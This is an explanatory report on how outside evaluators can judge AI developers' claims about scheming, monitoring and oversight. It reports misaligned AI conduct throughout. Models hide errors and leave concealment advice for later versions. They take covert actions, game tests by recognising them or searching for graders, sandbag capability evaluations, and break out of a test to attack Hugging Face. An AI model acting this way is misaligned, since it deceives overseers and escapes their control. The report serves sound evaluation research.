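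Evaluators could also test tools on natural flaws that nobody has found yet. Each team would examine a new model and file sealed predictions, for example that the model gives worse medical advice to users who write in a certain dialect. The evaluators would then check the predictions by experiment, along with some decoys of their own. IARPA tested election forecasts in a similar way. This method would measure how many of a tool's predictions are correct, but not how many flaws it missed, because nobody would have a complete list of the model's flaws.

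## Judging oversight claims

Modern language models, unlike the image classifiers NIST tested in TrojAI, can often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave better as a result. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is a particular problem for oversight claims because evaluators want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is checking.

In most oversight claims, a developer says that its tests and monitors would catch serious bad behaviour, then reports that they have caught little or none. You can't tell from that result alone whether the model is safe or the tests are weak.

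In July 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in testing AI models for scheming, published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scheming means pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend while hiding this from them. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its results, reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Both findings can be true, since Apollo compared the model with others and didn't call any of them safe, which a reader who saw only its result could easily have missed.

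### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10 percent chance a model would sabotage safety research if it had the opportunity. If the test would expose 90 percent of such models and never flags a harmless one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the test would expose only 20 percent of them, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. For any test that flags no harmless models, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance beforehand and *d* is the share of dangerous models the test would expose.

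Developers rarely know *d*. They can plant bad behaviour in similar models and count how often the test catches it, as in an auditing game, or they can check whether the model could fool the test. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, argued in 2026 that neither method, as developers currently use it, is strong evidence that the tests are reliable. Its example was Anthropic's conclusion that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion depends on Anthropic's tests being good enough to have found such tendencies.

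Clean results still have some value, but Redwood's criticism means that a developer who reports one should also estimate *d* and explain where the estimate came from. A funder can ask for this in the contract, just as it would ask a flaw-detection team for its false-alarm rate.

### A test of anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published the results of an attempt to train scheming out of two models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the method, which was to train the models to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting. The list included taking no covert actions, reporting any violations and refusing to act when the principles conflict with the task.

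The researchers measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. These actions are a substitute for scheming, but a model might leave out an awkward fact without having any hidden goal. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains that the researchers chose this measure because o3 and o4-mini weren't yet capable of full-blown schemes.

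OpenAI did most of the training, and Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. The separation wasn't complete, since Apollo also built some of the training environments and the two organisations shared the training and test data. But different researchers built the test environments, using different methods and covering different uses of AI. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total.

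After the training, o3 took covert actions in 0.4 percent of cases, down from 13 percent, and o4-mini in 0.3 percent, down from 8.7 percent, both roughly thirtyfold reductions. OpenAI then ran an internal test on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The rate of deception there fell by a little more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two results aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. But a funder should probably give more weight to the smaller improvement, because the conversations were closer to what users do.

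A few serious failures remained after training. According to The Decoder, models sometimes cited the anti-scheming principles correctly and acted covertly anyway, or misquoted them to justify deception. When the researchers trained a model further for performance alone, covert actions increased again. Developers keep training their models, so a good result may apply only to the version the evaluators tested.

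OpenAI also acknowledges that when training reduces visible scheming, the model may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better, and that test scores would look the same in either case.

### How evaluation awareness affects the results

To find out whether the models behaved well partly because they recognised the tests, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and less common when they inserted such passages. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), explains that the inserted passages came from the model's own reasoning in other transcripts.

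Because the researchers changed only the passages about testing, this is good evidence that evaluation awareness caused some of the good behaviour, but it doesn't show how much. Hobbhahn noted that the edits didn't switch the behaviour fully on or off, and suggested that deleting a visible thought may leave the model's underlying suspicion in place.

The anti-scheming training at least doubled the rate at which models reasoned about being tested. The researchers had removed examples of such reasoning from an early stage of the training, but it reappeared.

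Anti-scheming training isn't the only cause of increased reasoning about being tested. Hobbhahn compared an early and a late checkpoint (copies of a model saved partway through training) from a separate, larger OpenAI training run that used a bigger model. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and had nothing to do with scheming, but the share of cases in which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The late checkpoint regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it, and often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before.

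A figure like 20.6 percent counts only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Hobbhahn asked how far anyone could trust the remaining 80 percent. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and does so in 0.4 percent of test runs. If it recognises 20 percent of tests and always says so, its rate in real use would be 0.4 / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5 percent, and the correction would hardly matter. If it recognises 90 percent but says so only a fifth of the time, the rate would be 4 percent. The transcripts would look about the same in both cases, with roughly a fifth of them mentioning a test.

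Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, but this takes a lot of work and doesn't always succeed. For one test, Apollo had to convince an OpenAI model that the company was developing a particular successor. The model insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo rewrote the scenario to match.

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can also suppress the features associated with fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. Hobbhahn thought questions about cause and effect remained open. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators will need this sort of access, because reading a model's output won't reveal suspicions the model doesn't write down. Hobbhahn worried more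 broadly that any remedy might make evaluation awareness less visible without making it less common.

### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models

Since testing a finished model can't settle whether it schemes, outsiders have tried to break the claim that it doesn't scheme into parts that need different evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt written mostly by Apollo Research staff, sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October 2026, Apollo published four claims that it thinks every such argument has to make.

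Apollo is about to test claims like these at a developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors, including a team of six from Apollo that will work inside the company for four months, with limits on what it can see and publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening the safeguards on itself or a later model:

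- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

#### Training

An evaluator can judge the claim about training only by looking at the training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why testing the finished model may not be enough. Tests won't expose a scheming model that is good at choosing when to misbehave if nobody can follow its reasoning. But an earlier checkpoint may have been clumsier or may have reasoned more openly. Apollo is very uncertain about this, but thinks it is likely enough to justify checking. It also plans to conduct such assessments itself, so it has a stake in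 the argument.

Apollo proposes three sources of evidence. Evaluators could run the same scheming tests on a series of checkpoints, which might show a tendency that grew and then disappeared from view. They could also inspect the training data and the rewards. If a coding task gives full marks to a model that deletes a failing test and reports success, it teaches the model to deceive, and finding many such tasks would count heavily against the claim. Finding none in a random sample would support the claim but not prove it. If 3,000 randomly chosen tasks include no rewarded deception, the true share could still be about 1 in 1,000, or a thousand tasks in a run of a million.

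The remaining source is the developer's record of what it changed during training and why. If OpenAI sees alarming reasoning, fixing the faulty reward that caused it is reassuring, but repeatedly training the model on nicer-looking reasoning may teach it to hide such thoughts. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, so evaluators need the whole record. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable.

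#### Evaluations

The claim about evaluations is the easiest to refute, because one well-documented case of subversion that other testers can reproduce is enough. Whether it can be confirmed depends on what counts as "strong". An evaluator would want to know that testers from outside OpenAI chose the scenarios, that the same tests catch models with planted subversive behaviour, and that the model couldn't easily tell the scenarios from real work.

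The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tried to measure the last of these. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 in simulations of an AI company, as research assistants with the chance to sabotage safety research. The team separately studied whether the models could distinguish a test from real use and whether they tended to do so. The distinction is useful because a model may be able to tell but never mention it. The evidence was uneven because AISI could read the full chains of thought of the Claude models but not those of GPT-5.

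A report on such tests also has to state which claim they were meant to support, as OpenAI says the most useful evaluation reports do. A scenario that pushes a model hard towards sabotage may show what the model is capable of, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would commit sabotage in ordinary work.

#### Internal use

Records of real work avoid part of the problem with evaluation awareness, because the model isn't in a test. But OpenAI can count only the attempts it notices. An evaluator could estimate what share it misses by hiding staged attempts in the records. If reviewers find 35 of 50 staged attempts, they catch about 70 percent (95 percent interval, 56 to 81). If they then flag no real attempts, there could still have been one, since at that rate they would miss a single attempt 30 percent of the time. They would miss all of three attempts less than 3 percent of the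 time. These figures assume that real attempts are no harder to spot than staged ones.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 and found several weaknesses. It adds that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but that the reviewers haven't verified this. A clean record from before the fixes is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

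Reviewers who find an incident still have to interpret it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes an experiment to find out whether the model knew that OpenAI didn't want this. Researchers would tell the model that they were watching its progress closely and see whether it attacked less often. If it did, it probably knew the attack was unwanted, and its behavior would be much closer to subversion than to a misunderstanding. If the rate stayed the same, the model might not have known the attack was unwanted, or might not have cared whether anyone was watching.

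#### Detectability

Much of the rest depends on the claim about detectability, because evaluators often rely on a model's chain of thought to tell an honest mistake from deception. The claim would be stronger if independent reviewers could reliably pick out models with planted subversive goals by reading only the chains of thought, and weaker if a model acted covertly without any sign of it in its reasoning.

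The 2025 anti-scheming study gives some reason to doubt that overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning. The Decoder reports that the models' reasoning contained strange private vocabulary. Some words had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers" for human overseers, but others changed meaning from case to case. In some transcripts, a model settled on the right action in its reasoning and then did something else. OpenAI says the study's results depend on being able to read and trust this reasoning, and urges developers to avoid training that makes it less readable.

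An evaluator therefore can't treat the four claims as separate layers of protection. If reviewers can't follow a model's reasoning, they are also more likely to miss attempts in the internal records and misread test results. An evaluator who confirms three claims but leaves detectability open should express much less confidence than "three out of four" suggests.

### AISI's underperformance exercise

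Developers test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, to decide which safeguards it needs. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on these tests, could lead its developers to use too few safeguards. AISI ran an auditing game to find out whether investigators could detect sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained some to do badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it, which showed that it was holding back and hadn't lost the ability. The other models were harmless, though the red team could give them odd habits as decoys. A harmless model's scores were not allowed to fall more than five points below those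 of the model it started from.

A blue team of similar size, which didn't know how the red team had trained the models, had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90 percent confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50 percent confident of this for any harmless model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The requirement for clear evidence is worth copying, since the people who act on an evaluation need to understand its reasoning.

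The teams first played a practice game with simple models, in which the blue team missed one of the two underperformers. For the final game, the red team made harder models. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read their transcripts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as underperformers. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours with the same models and could also train them. It found the underperformer it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly overall.

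In the exercise, a skilled blue team with six weeks' worth of working hours couldn't reliably tell which of the five models were underperforming. It got two right, as would someone who called all five underperformers. That score doesn't show that the team was worse than chance, because tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time.

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to one of the test questions. This restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes also raised the scores of harmless ones, so it couldn't show which models had been holding back. Evaluators who only want an accurate score could still train every model this way before testing it and use the higher result, which is close to what Taylor and colleagues recommend in the short term.

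The exercise used only ten models, counting the practice game, and one blue team, so it can't provide a general detection rate. The flaws were also planted. A model that decided by itself to underperform might be easier to catch, because it might reason about its plan, or harder, because it might adapt to the investigation. Researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI co-wrote the paper with AISI, so the exercise wasn't entirely the government's own. But the designers had little to gain from the blue team's failure, and they published it.

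### AI systems as judges

An evaluation of internal use can involve far more records than people can read, so evaluators increasingly use AI systems for some of the judging. Three outside researchers had to do this when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged in their report that the AI agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An evaluation team can measure its own agents' reliability by giving them staged records too.

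In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a long passage, and the judge had to answer a question about it without reading it. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

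The questions and answers came from an existing reading test, so the researchers couldn't adjust the answer key to suit their method. But they chose the test and ran the experiment themselves, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. The judges' only disadvantage was missing information. A person overseeing a very capable system may have all the information and still lack the skill to follow its arguments, in which case debate might help much less. To test that case, an evaluator would need questions that are too hard for the judge but whose answers someone else knows for certain, such as where the planted errors are in a long proof.

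### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Some people who do this work think it's too early to talk about verifying developers' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a September essay, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and calls their current claims "far too high-level and imprecise". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to do well on them.

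Cotra thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and testing them in varied ways. They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy a safety technique in enough detail to learn whether it works for them, which is hard to do privately because they are competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

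She admits that full openness isn't possible. METR, where she works, published the methods of its Hugging Face investigation but not the instructions it gave its AI agents. Evaluators would also have to keep their current scenarios secret, as with any sequestered test set.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI came about two months after Cotra's essay and partly addresses it, because the four claims are much more specific than a general assurance that a model is safe. They are still vague compared with an ARPA milestone. Before starting work, an evaluation team could replace "detectable" with a target. For example, reviewers reading only the chains of thought might have to flag at least 90 percent of 200 staged cases of subversion and no more than 1 in 1,000 ordinary sessions. OpenAI would probably argue about the numbers, and in doing so would reveal what it thinks its monitors can do.

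Evaluators have reason to judge these claims now, even without settled methods. They can refute a claim long before they know how to confirm one, and the weaknesses METR and Redwood found were useful to OpenAI without an agreed theory of scheming. Developers will also keep releasing models in the meantime. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is hard to know whether current evaluations are sufficient, but that their results are among the industry's best evidence on safety.

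Evaluators can sometimes reach positive conclusions too, if the claim is narrow enough. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that test results often reveal little about behaviour outside the settings tested. He also said there is now fairly strong evidence that when today's models cheat on tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. That conclusion could be wrong, and it may not hold for the next generation of models, but it is more specific than "the model is safe" and one good counterexample would refute it.

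## Who can judge safety research

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. He told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. A funder who needs an evaluation team must choose one of them or persuade somebody else to learn the work, and none of the candidates is ideal.

### Five things a judge needs

Judges need nearly as much technical skill as the researchers they evaluate. Someone who couldn't have built an interpretability tool will probably not think of the control that exposes its weakness. TrojAI's evaluators thought of such a control when they added decoy words to their probe experiment.

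A judge should also have no stake in the result. Money is the obvious stake, but a judge may also have friends at the company, hope for a job there, or have spent years on a competing method.

The judge also needs enough access to test the claim as stated. Anyone can try a steering method on a public model, but checking whether a model tried to sabotage work inside OpenAI requires OpenAI's internal records.

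A judge needs enough staff and computing power to repeat the test with fresh material, because developers release new models every few months and a verdict on an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

Finally, somebody has to act on the verdict. An ARPA programme manager can stop a performer's funding, whereas a nonprofit's critical report may embarrass a company but can't stop it releasing a model.

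In an ARPA programme, the agency's contracts and budget give evaluators access, capacity and standing, so the agency only has to find people who are skilled and independent. An outside group that wants to judge an AI company has to get access from that company, find its own funding, and rely mostly on public attention for its standing. Each of these dependencies can reduce its independence.

### Why the most skilled judges have ties

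Beth Barnes worked as a researcher at OpenAI for three years, then left in 2022 and founded METR. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests of AI models, and she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Her history is typical of the field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

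METR has been unusually open about its ties to AI companies. It disclosed in one report that some project members had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some company employees. Developers give METR access to unreleased models and free use of their products, which METR says encourages it to stay on cordial terms with them. METR can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, and it says on its research site that it takes no payment for assessing risks. A METR researcher who writes a harsh report could therefore get less access next time and lose some friends, but wouldn't lose a fee.

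A judge's history can also bias it against the company. Barnes told TIME that she expected to be more effective at advocating for safety from outside OpenAI, so a developer could fairly ask whether METR is too ready to find danger. But in its November review, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk was low, which gives some reassurance.

Future jobs are a harder problem because disclosures of current interests don't reveal them. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reported that even some companies that build products on other firms' models were making eight-figure job offers. A nonprofit or a university can't match that. A young researcher who tests Anthropic's models this year may well want to work there next year, and would have a reason to soften any criticism.

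### Comparing the candidates

The commercial candidates include Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic pays to test its safeguards; Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools; and Vals AI, which builds benchmarks of professional work. Government safety institutes are also candidates, and they have more official standing than any group in the table. The table's entries are rough judgements about each group as a whole, and individual organisations vary a good deal.

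| Judge | Skill | Stake in the result | Access | Capacity to repeat the test | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | High in interpretability, uneven in oversight | Little money at stake, but many have methods of their own | Mostly public models | Low unless a funder pays | Scientific reputation |
| Nonprofits (METR, Apollo, Transluce, Redwood) | High | They need developers' goodwill, and some invent methods | Good, on the developer's terms | Small staffs | Public attention |
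| Commercial firms (Goodfire, Accenture, Vals AI) | Varies | Developers may be clients, partners or buyers | Whatever the client allows | Can grow quickly | Strong with the client |
| Rival developers | Very high | They compete with the company they judge | Mostly public models | High, if they choose to use it | Companies listen, but readers may suspect the motive |
| AI systems as graders | Uneven | May favour related models | Whatever the evaluators provide | Very high | None without a person who vouches for the result |

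The table leaves out a developer's own staff, who have the most access. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, their assessment of Anthropic's models, with one review by two Anthropic researchers and another by METR. Internal reviewers can catch errors that outsiders lack the background to notice, but they work for the company whose models they are judging, so Anthropic was right to publish an outside review too.

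### University groups

Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, pointed out to NPR that academics outside evaluation organisations can also act as evaluators. Some already have in ARPA programmes. Maxwell's university centre helped choose Babel's languages, and two university-run laboratories were on TrojAI's evaluation team. In both cases, a government agency paid for the staff and the computing.

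Academics build careers on new results, so without such a contract they have less reason to rerun last year's test on this year's model. Building a benchmark that others can run suits them better. Many interpretability claims concern public models, so access isn't a problem for testing them.

The main danger with academic evaluators is that they may be attached to their own ideas. An academic who invented a rival method might test a tool thoroughly and still write the test's rules to favor their own method. A funder can ask each evaluator for a list of the methods they have published, which is easier to check than friendships or career plans.

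### Nonprofits

Nonprofits with small staffs do most of the outside work on oversight claims. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has probably grown by less than those figures suggest. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, up from 20 in 2024.

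In 2026, METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, spent eleven weeks studying the company's research speed, investigated the Hugging Face attack and, with Redwood, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Under the November agreement with OpenAI, it also plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. More money will help, but METR can raise funds faster than it can hire people with the right skills.

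METR, a small organisation, is therefore judging both leading rivals, and any blind spot in its methods will probably affect both verdicts. The case for funding several performers applies to evaluators too. OpenAI chose four assessors but gave them mostly different tasks, so few questions are likely to get two independent verdicts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's late-training tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what it should. Apollo will work on its four claims about subversion.

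Nonprofits also develop methods that others should judge. Apollo built some of the environments for OpenAI's anti-scheming training, so it would be a poor choice to judge whether that training works. Its independence is less of a concern when it investigates a training run it had no part in.

### Commercial firms

Companies can grow quickly if customers or investors pay for it. Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC, and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* names Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor. Andreessen Horowitz is also a major backer of OpenAI, according to Renbarger and Weber. Nothing suggests that it has influenced a score, but it would profit if OpenAI's models looked good. Vals AI could reduce this concern by publishing enough of its method for outsiders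 to repeat a sample of its tests.

Anthropic has chosen Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values, and Anthropic pays for the work. A different part of Anthropic also works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release, according to NPR. Accenture is large enough to survive losing any one client, but its evaluators will know that their employer wants Anthropic's products to sell.

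Anthropic says evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture because the need is urgent. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but it doesn't make Accenture's verdict more independent.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire is probably the hardest case in the search for a skilled judge of interpretability claims. It is one of OpenAI's four assessors and will place its interpretability researchers inside OpenAI. They will use Goodfire's software to examine what happens inside models during training, looking for known risks and for problems that ordinary monitoring might miss.

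Goodfire's skill is hard to dispute. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* quotes an investor who described a team drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The investor had money in the company, but other reporting also links Goodfire to OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

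Altman's interest came up during talks about a possible partnership or takeover. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that he and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches its AI had caused. The reported price of more than $5 billion was over four times Goodfire's valuation of $1.25 billion when it raised money in February. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says Goodfire's managers thought it would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

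Goodfire turned down a lot of money to stay independent, which counts in its favour. But it reportedly did so because it hoped to sell to many AI developers, and they may not want to hire a firm that publicly embarrassed its last client. The owners also have a reason to keep OpenAI happy, since it might make a later offer.

OpenAI says Goodfire's work is meant to help monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and that the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. There is no reason to object to the work itself. OpenAI has written that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", and Goodfire may well do that for the researchers who read its findings.

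In an ARPA programme, Goodfire would be a performer. It applies its own tool to a client's problem and would like the tool to look good. If it reports that a model has a hidden defect, OpenAI's researchers can try to reproduce the defect, so the report would be useful whoever wrote it. If Goodfire finds nothing, the public learns very little until somebody has measured how often its tool misses a defect. Goodfire shouldn't measure that itself, but Apollo or a university group could do it by planting defects in some of OpenAI's training checkpoints.

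### Rival developers

Rival AI companies employ many of the people best able to test a model. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both companies switched off some of the safety filters around their models so that the tests could run.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of a joint exercise with OpenAI in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly in long simulated conversations. They judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as Claude overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including for bomb recipes. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, such as excessive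 praise or agreement. But o3 wrongly refused about 4 percent of requests in the extreme test scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

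Each company published results in which its rival did better, so neither seems to have used the exercise mainly to attack the other. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew the other was about to publish findings about it. This may have made their reports fairer or merely gentler. We can't tell from one friendly round how a company would report a seriously damaging result about a competitor.

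Anthropic couldn't use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it left out o3-pro because its testing tools didn't work well with that model. Both companies knew their own models much better than each other's, and both warned readers against precise comparisons.

One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which human testers had tried to make OpenAI's models disobey. OpenAI acknowledged that this gave Claude an advantage, because the conversations target the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. A funder who lets competing performers contribute test cases should expect the same effect and include cases aimed at every performer's system.

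The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI was most useful for finding things a company hadn't thought to look for. Anthropic's scenarios included whistleblowing, and OpenAI said such unusual tests helped check whether its models behaved well outside its usual benchmarks. But rivals rarely see each other's unreleased models or internal records, and a test of public models can go out of date quickly. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the two companies published.

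The exercise also tested models, whereas a funder of safety research usually wants to know whether a method works. Rivals could try a published method on their own models, where they have all the access they need. If Anthropic's researchers couldn't get an OpenAI monitoring technique to work on Claude, that would be informative, although they might not have tried very hard.

### AI systems as graders

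Bowman and colleagues could run thousands of conversations because Claude did most of the labour. One version of Claude Opus 4 played the user, inventing scenarios and pressing the tested model over many turns. Opus 4 then scored the conversations, including those with Claude models. The researchers hid the tested model's name, though in rare cases the model identified itself, and they read some of the conversations themselves. They said the scoring of long, unusual conversations was not completely reliable, and they trusted it most on serious misuse.

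Hiding the model's name helps, but a grader may still favour a familiar way of writing. It may also share the standards of a related model. If training has taught a family of models that lavish encouragement is kind, a grader from that family may not count it as flattery. Opus 4 gave o3 scores as good as Claude's or better on most of the tests, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put its own family ahead there, though it could still have narrowed the gap.

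Ordinary mistakes can change a result too. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did about as well as o3 only after the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's errors. More recent models still make mistakes, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found with their own AI agents.

Grading errors matter most when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 out of 1,000 conversations, and an AI grader catches 9 of the 10 from each. The grader also wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations from a model related to it and 5 percent from an unrelated one. It will flag about 39 conversations from the related model and 59 from the other, so the related model will appear to misbehave about a third less often, although both misbehave equally often.

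People can correct this by reading the 98 or so flagged conversations instead of all 2,000. They would find 9 real cases for each model. They would also need to check a random sample of the rest, or hide some staged cases among them, because a grader may miss the same kind of behaviour every time. Graders from two different companies can help identify doubtful cases for people to read, namely those on which the graders disagree. Agreement between the graders is limited evidence, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the graders may make the same mistakes.

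Evaluators should also keep the grader and its instructions secret from performers. The model in Anthropic's auditing game learned to exploit the quirks of automatic graders, and researchers who tune a system against a known grader can do the same by accident.

### Which judge for which claim

University groups are a good choice for testing whether an interpretability method has found a real mechanism in a public model. They have the skill and access to the model, and other groups can repeat the experiment. A funder should avoid choosing the inventor of a competing method to run the test, but can ask that person to suggest ways the claim might fail.

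To test a tool meant to find hidden flaws in models, an evaluator needs to train many models and keep secret, over several rounds, which ones contain planted flaws. A nonprofit or university laboratory with a long contract could do that, much as the laboratories on TrojAI's evaluation team did. A commercial rival of the tool's inventor could supply some of the models, since it would have a strong incentive to plant flaws that are hard to find. The evaluation team would still keep the answers and do the scoring.

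Rival developers are most useful for testing how a released model behaves and for trying out each other's published safety methods. Vals AI is better suited to evaluating claims about what models can do in professional work than claims about whether people can control them. Accenture could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which is closer to an ordinary audit than to research. AI graders can do the first reading in any of these evaluations if people measure the graders' errors.

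Far fewer groups can judge claims about a developer's training, internal monitors or unreleased models. METR, Apollo, Redwood and Transluce have the skill, but they can work only with the access the company grants. If the funder can afford it, two of them should test the same claim separately and compare answers only at the end. If there is money for only one, another group can still prepare the staged cases, so that the evaluators inside the company have to pass a blind test too.

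## What government safety institutes can contribute

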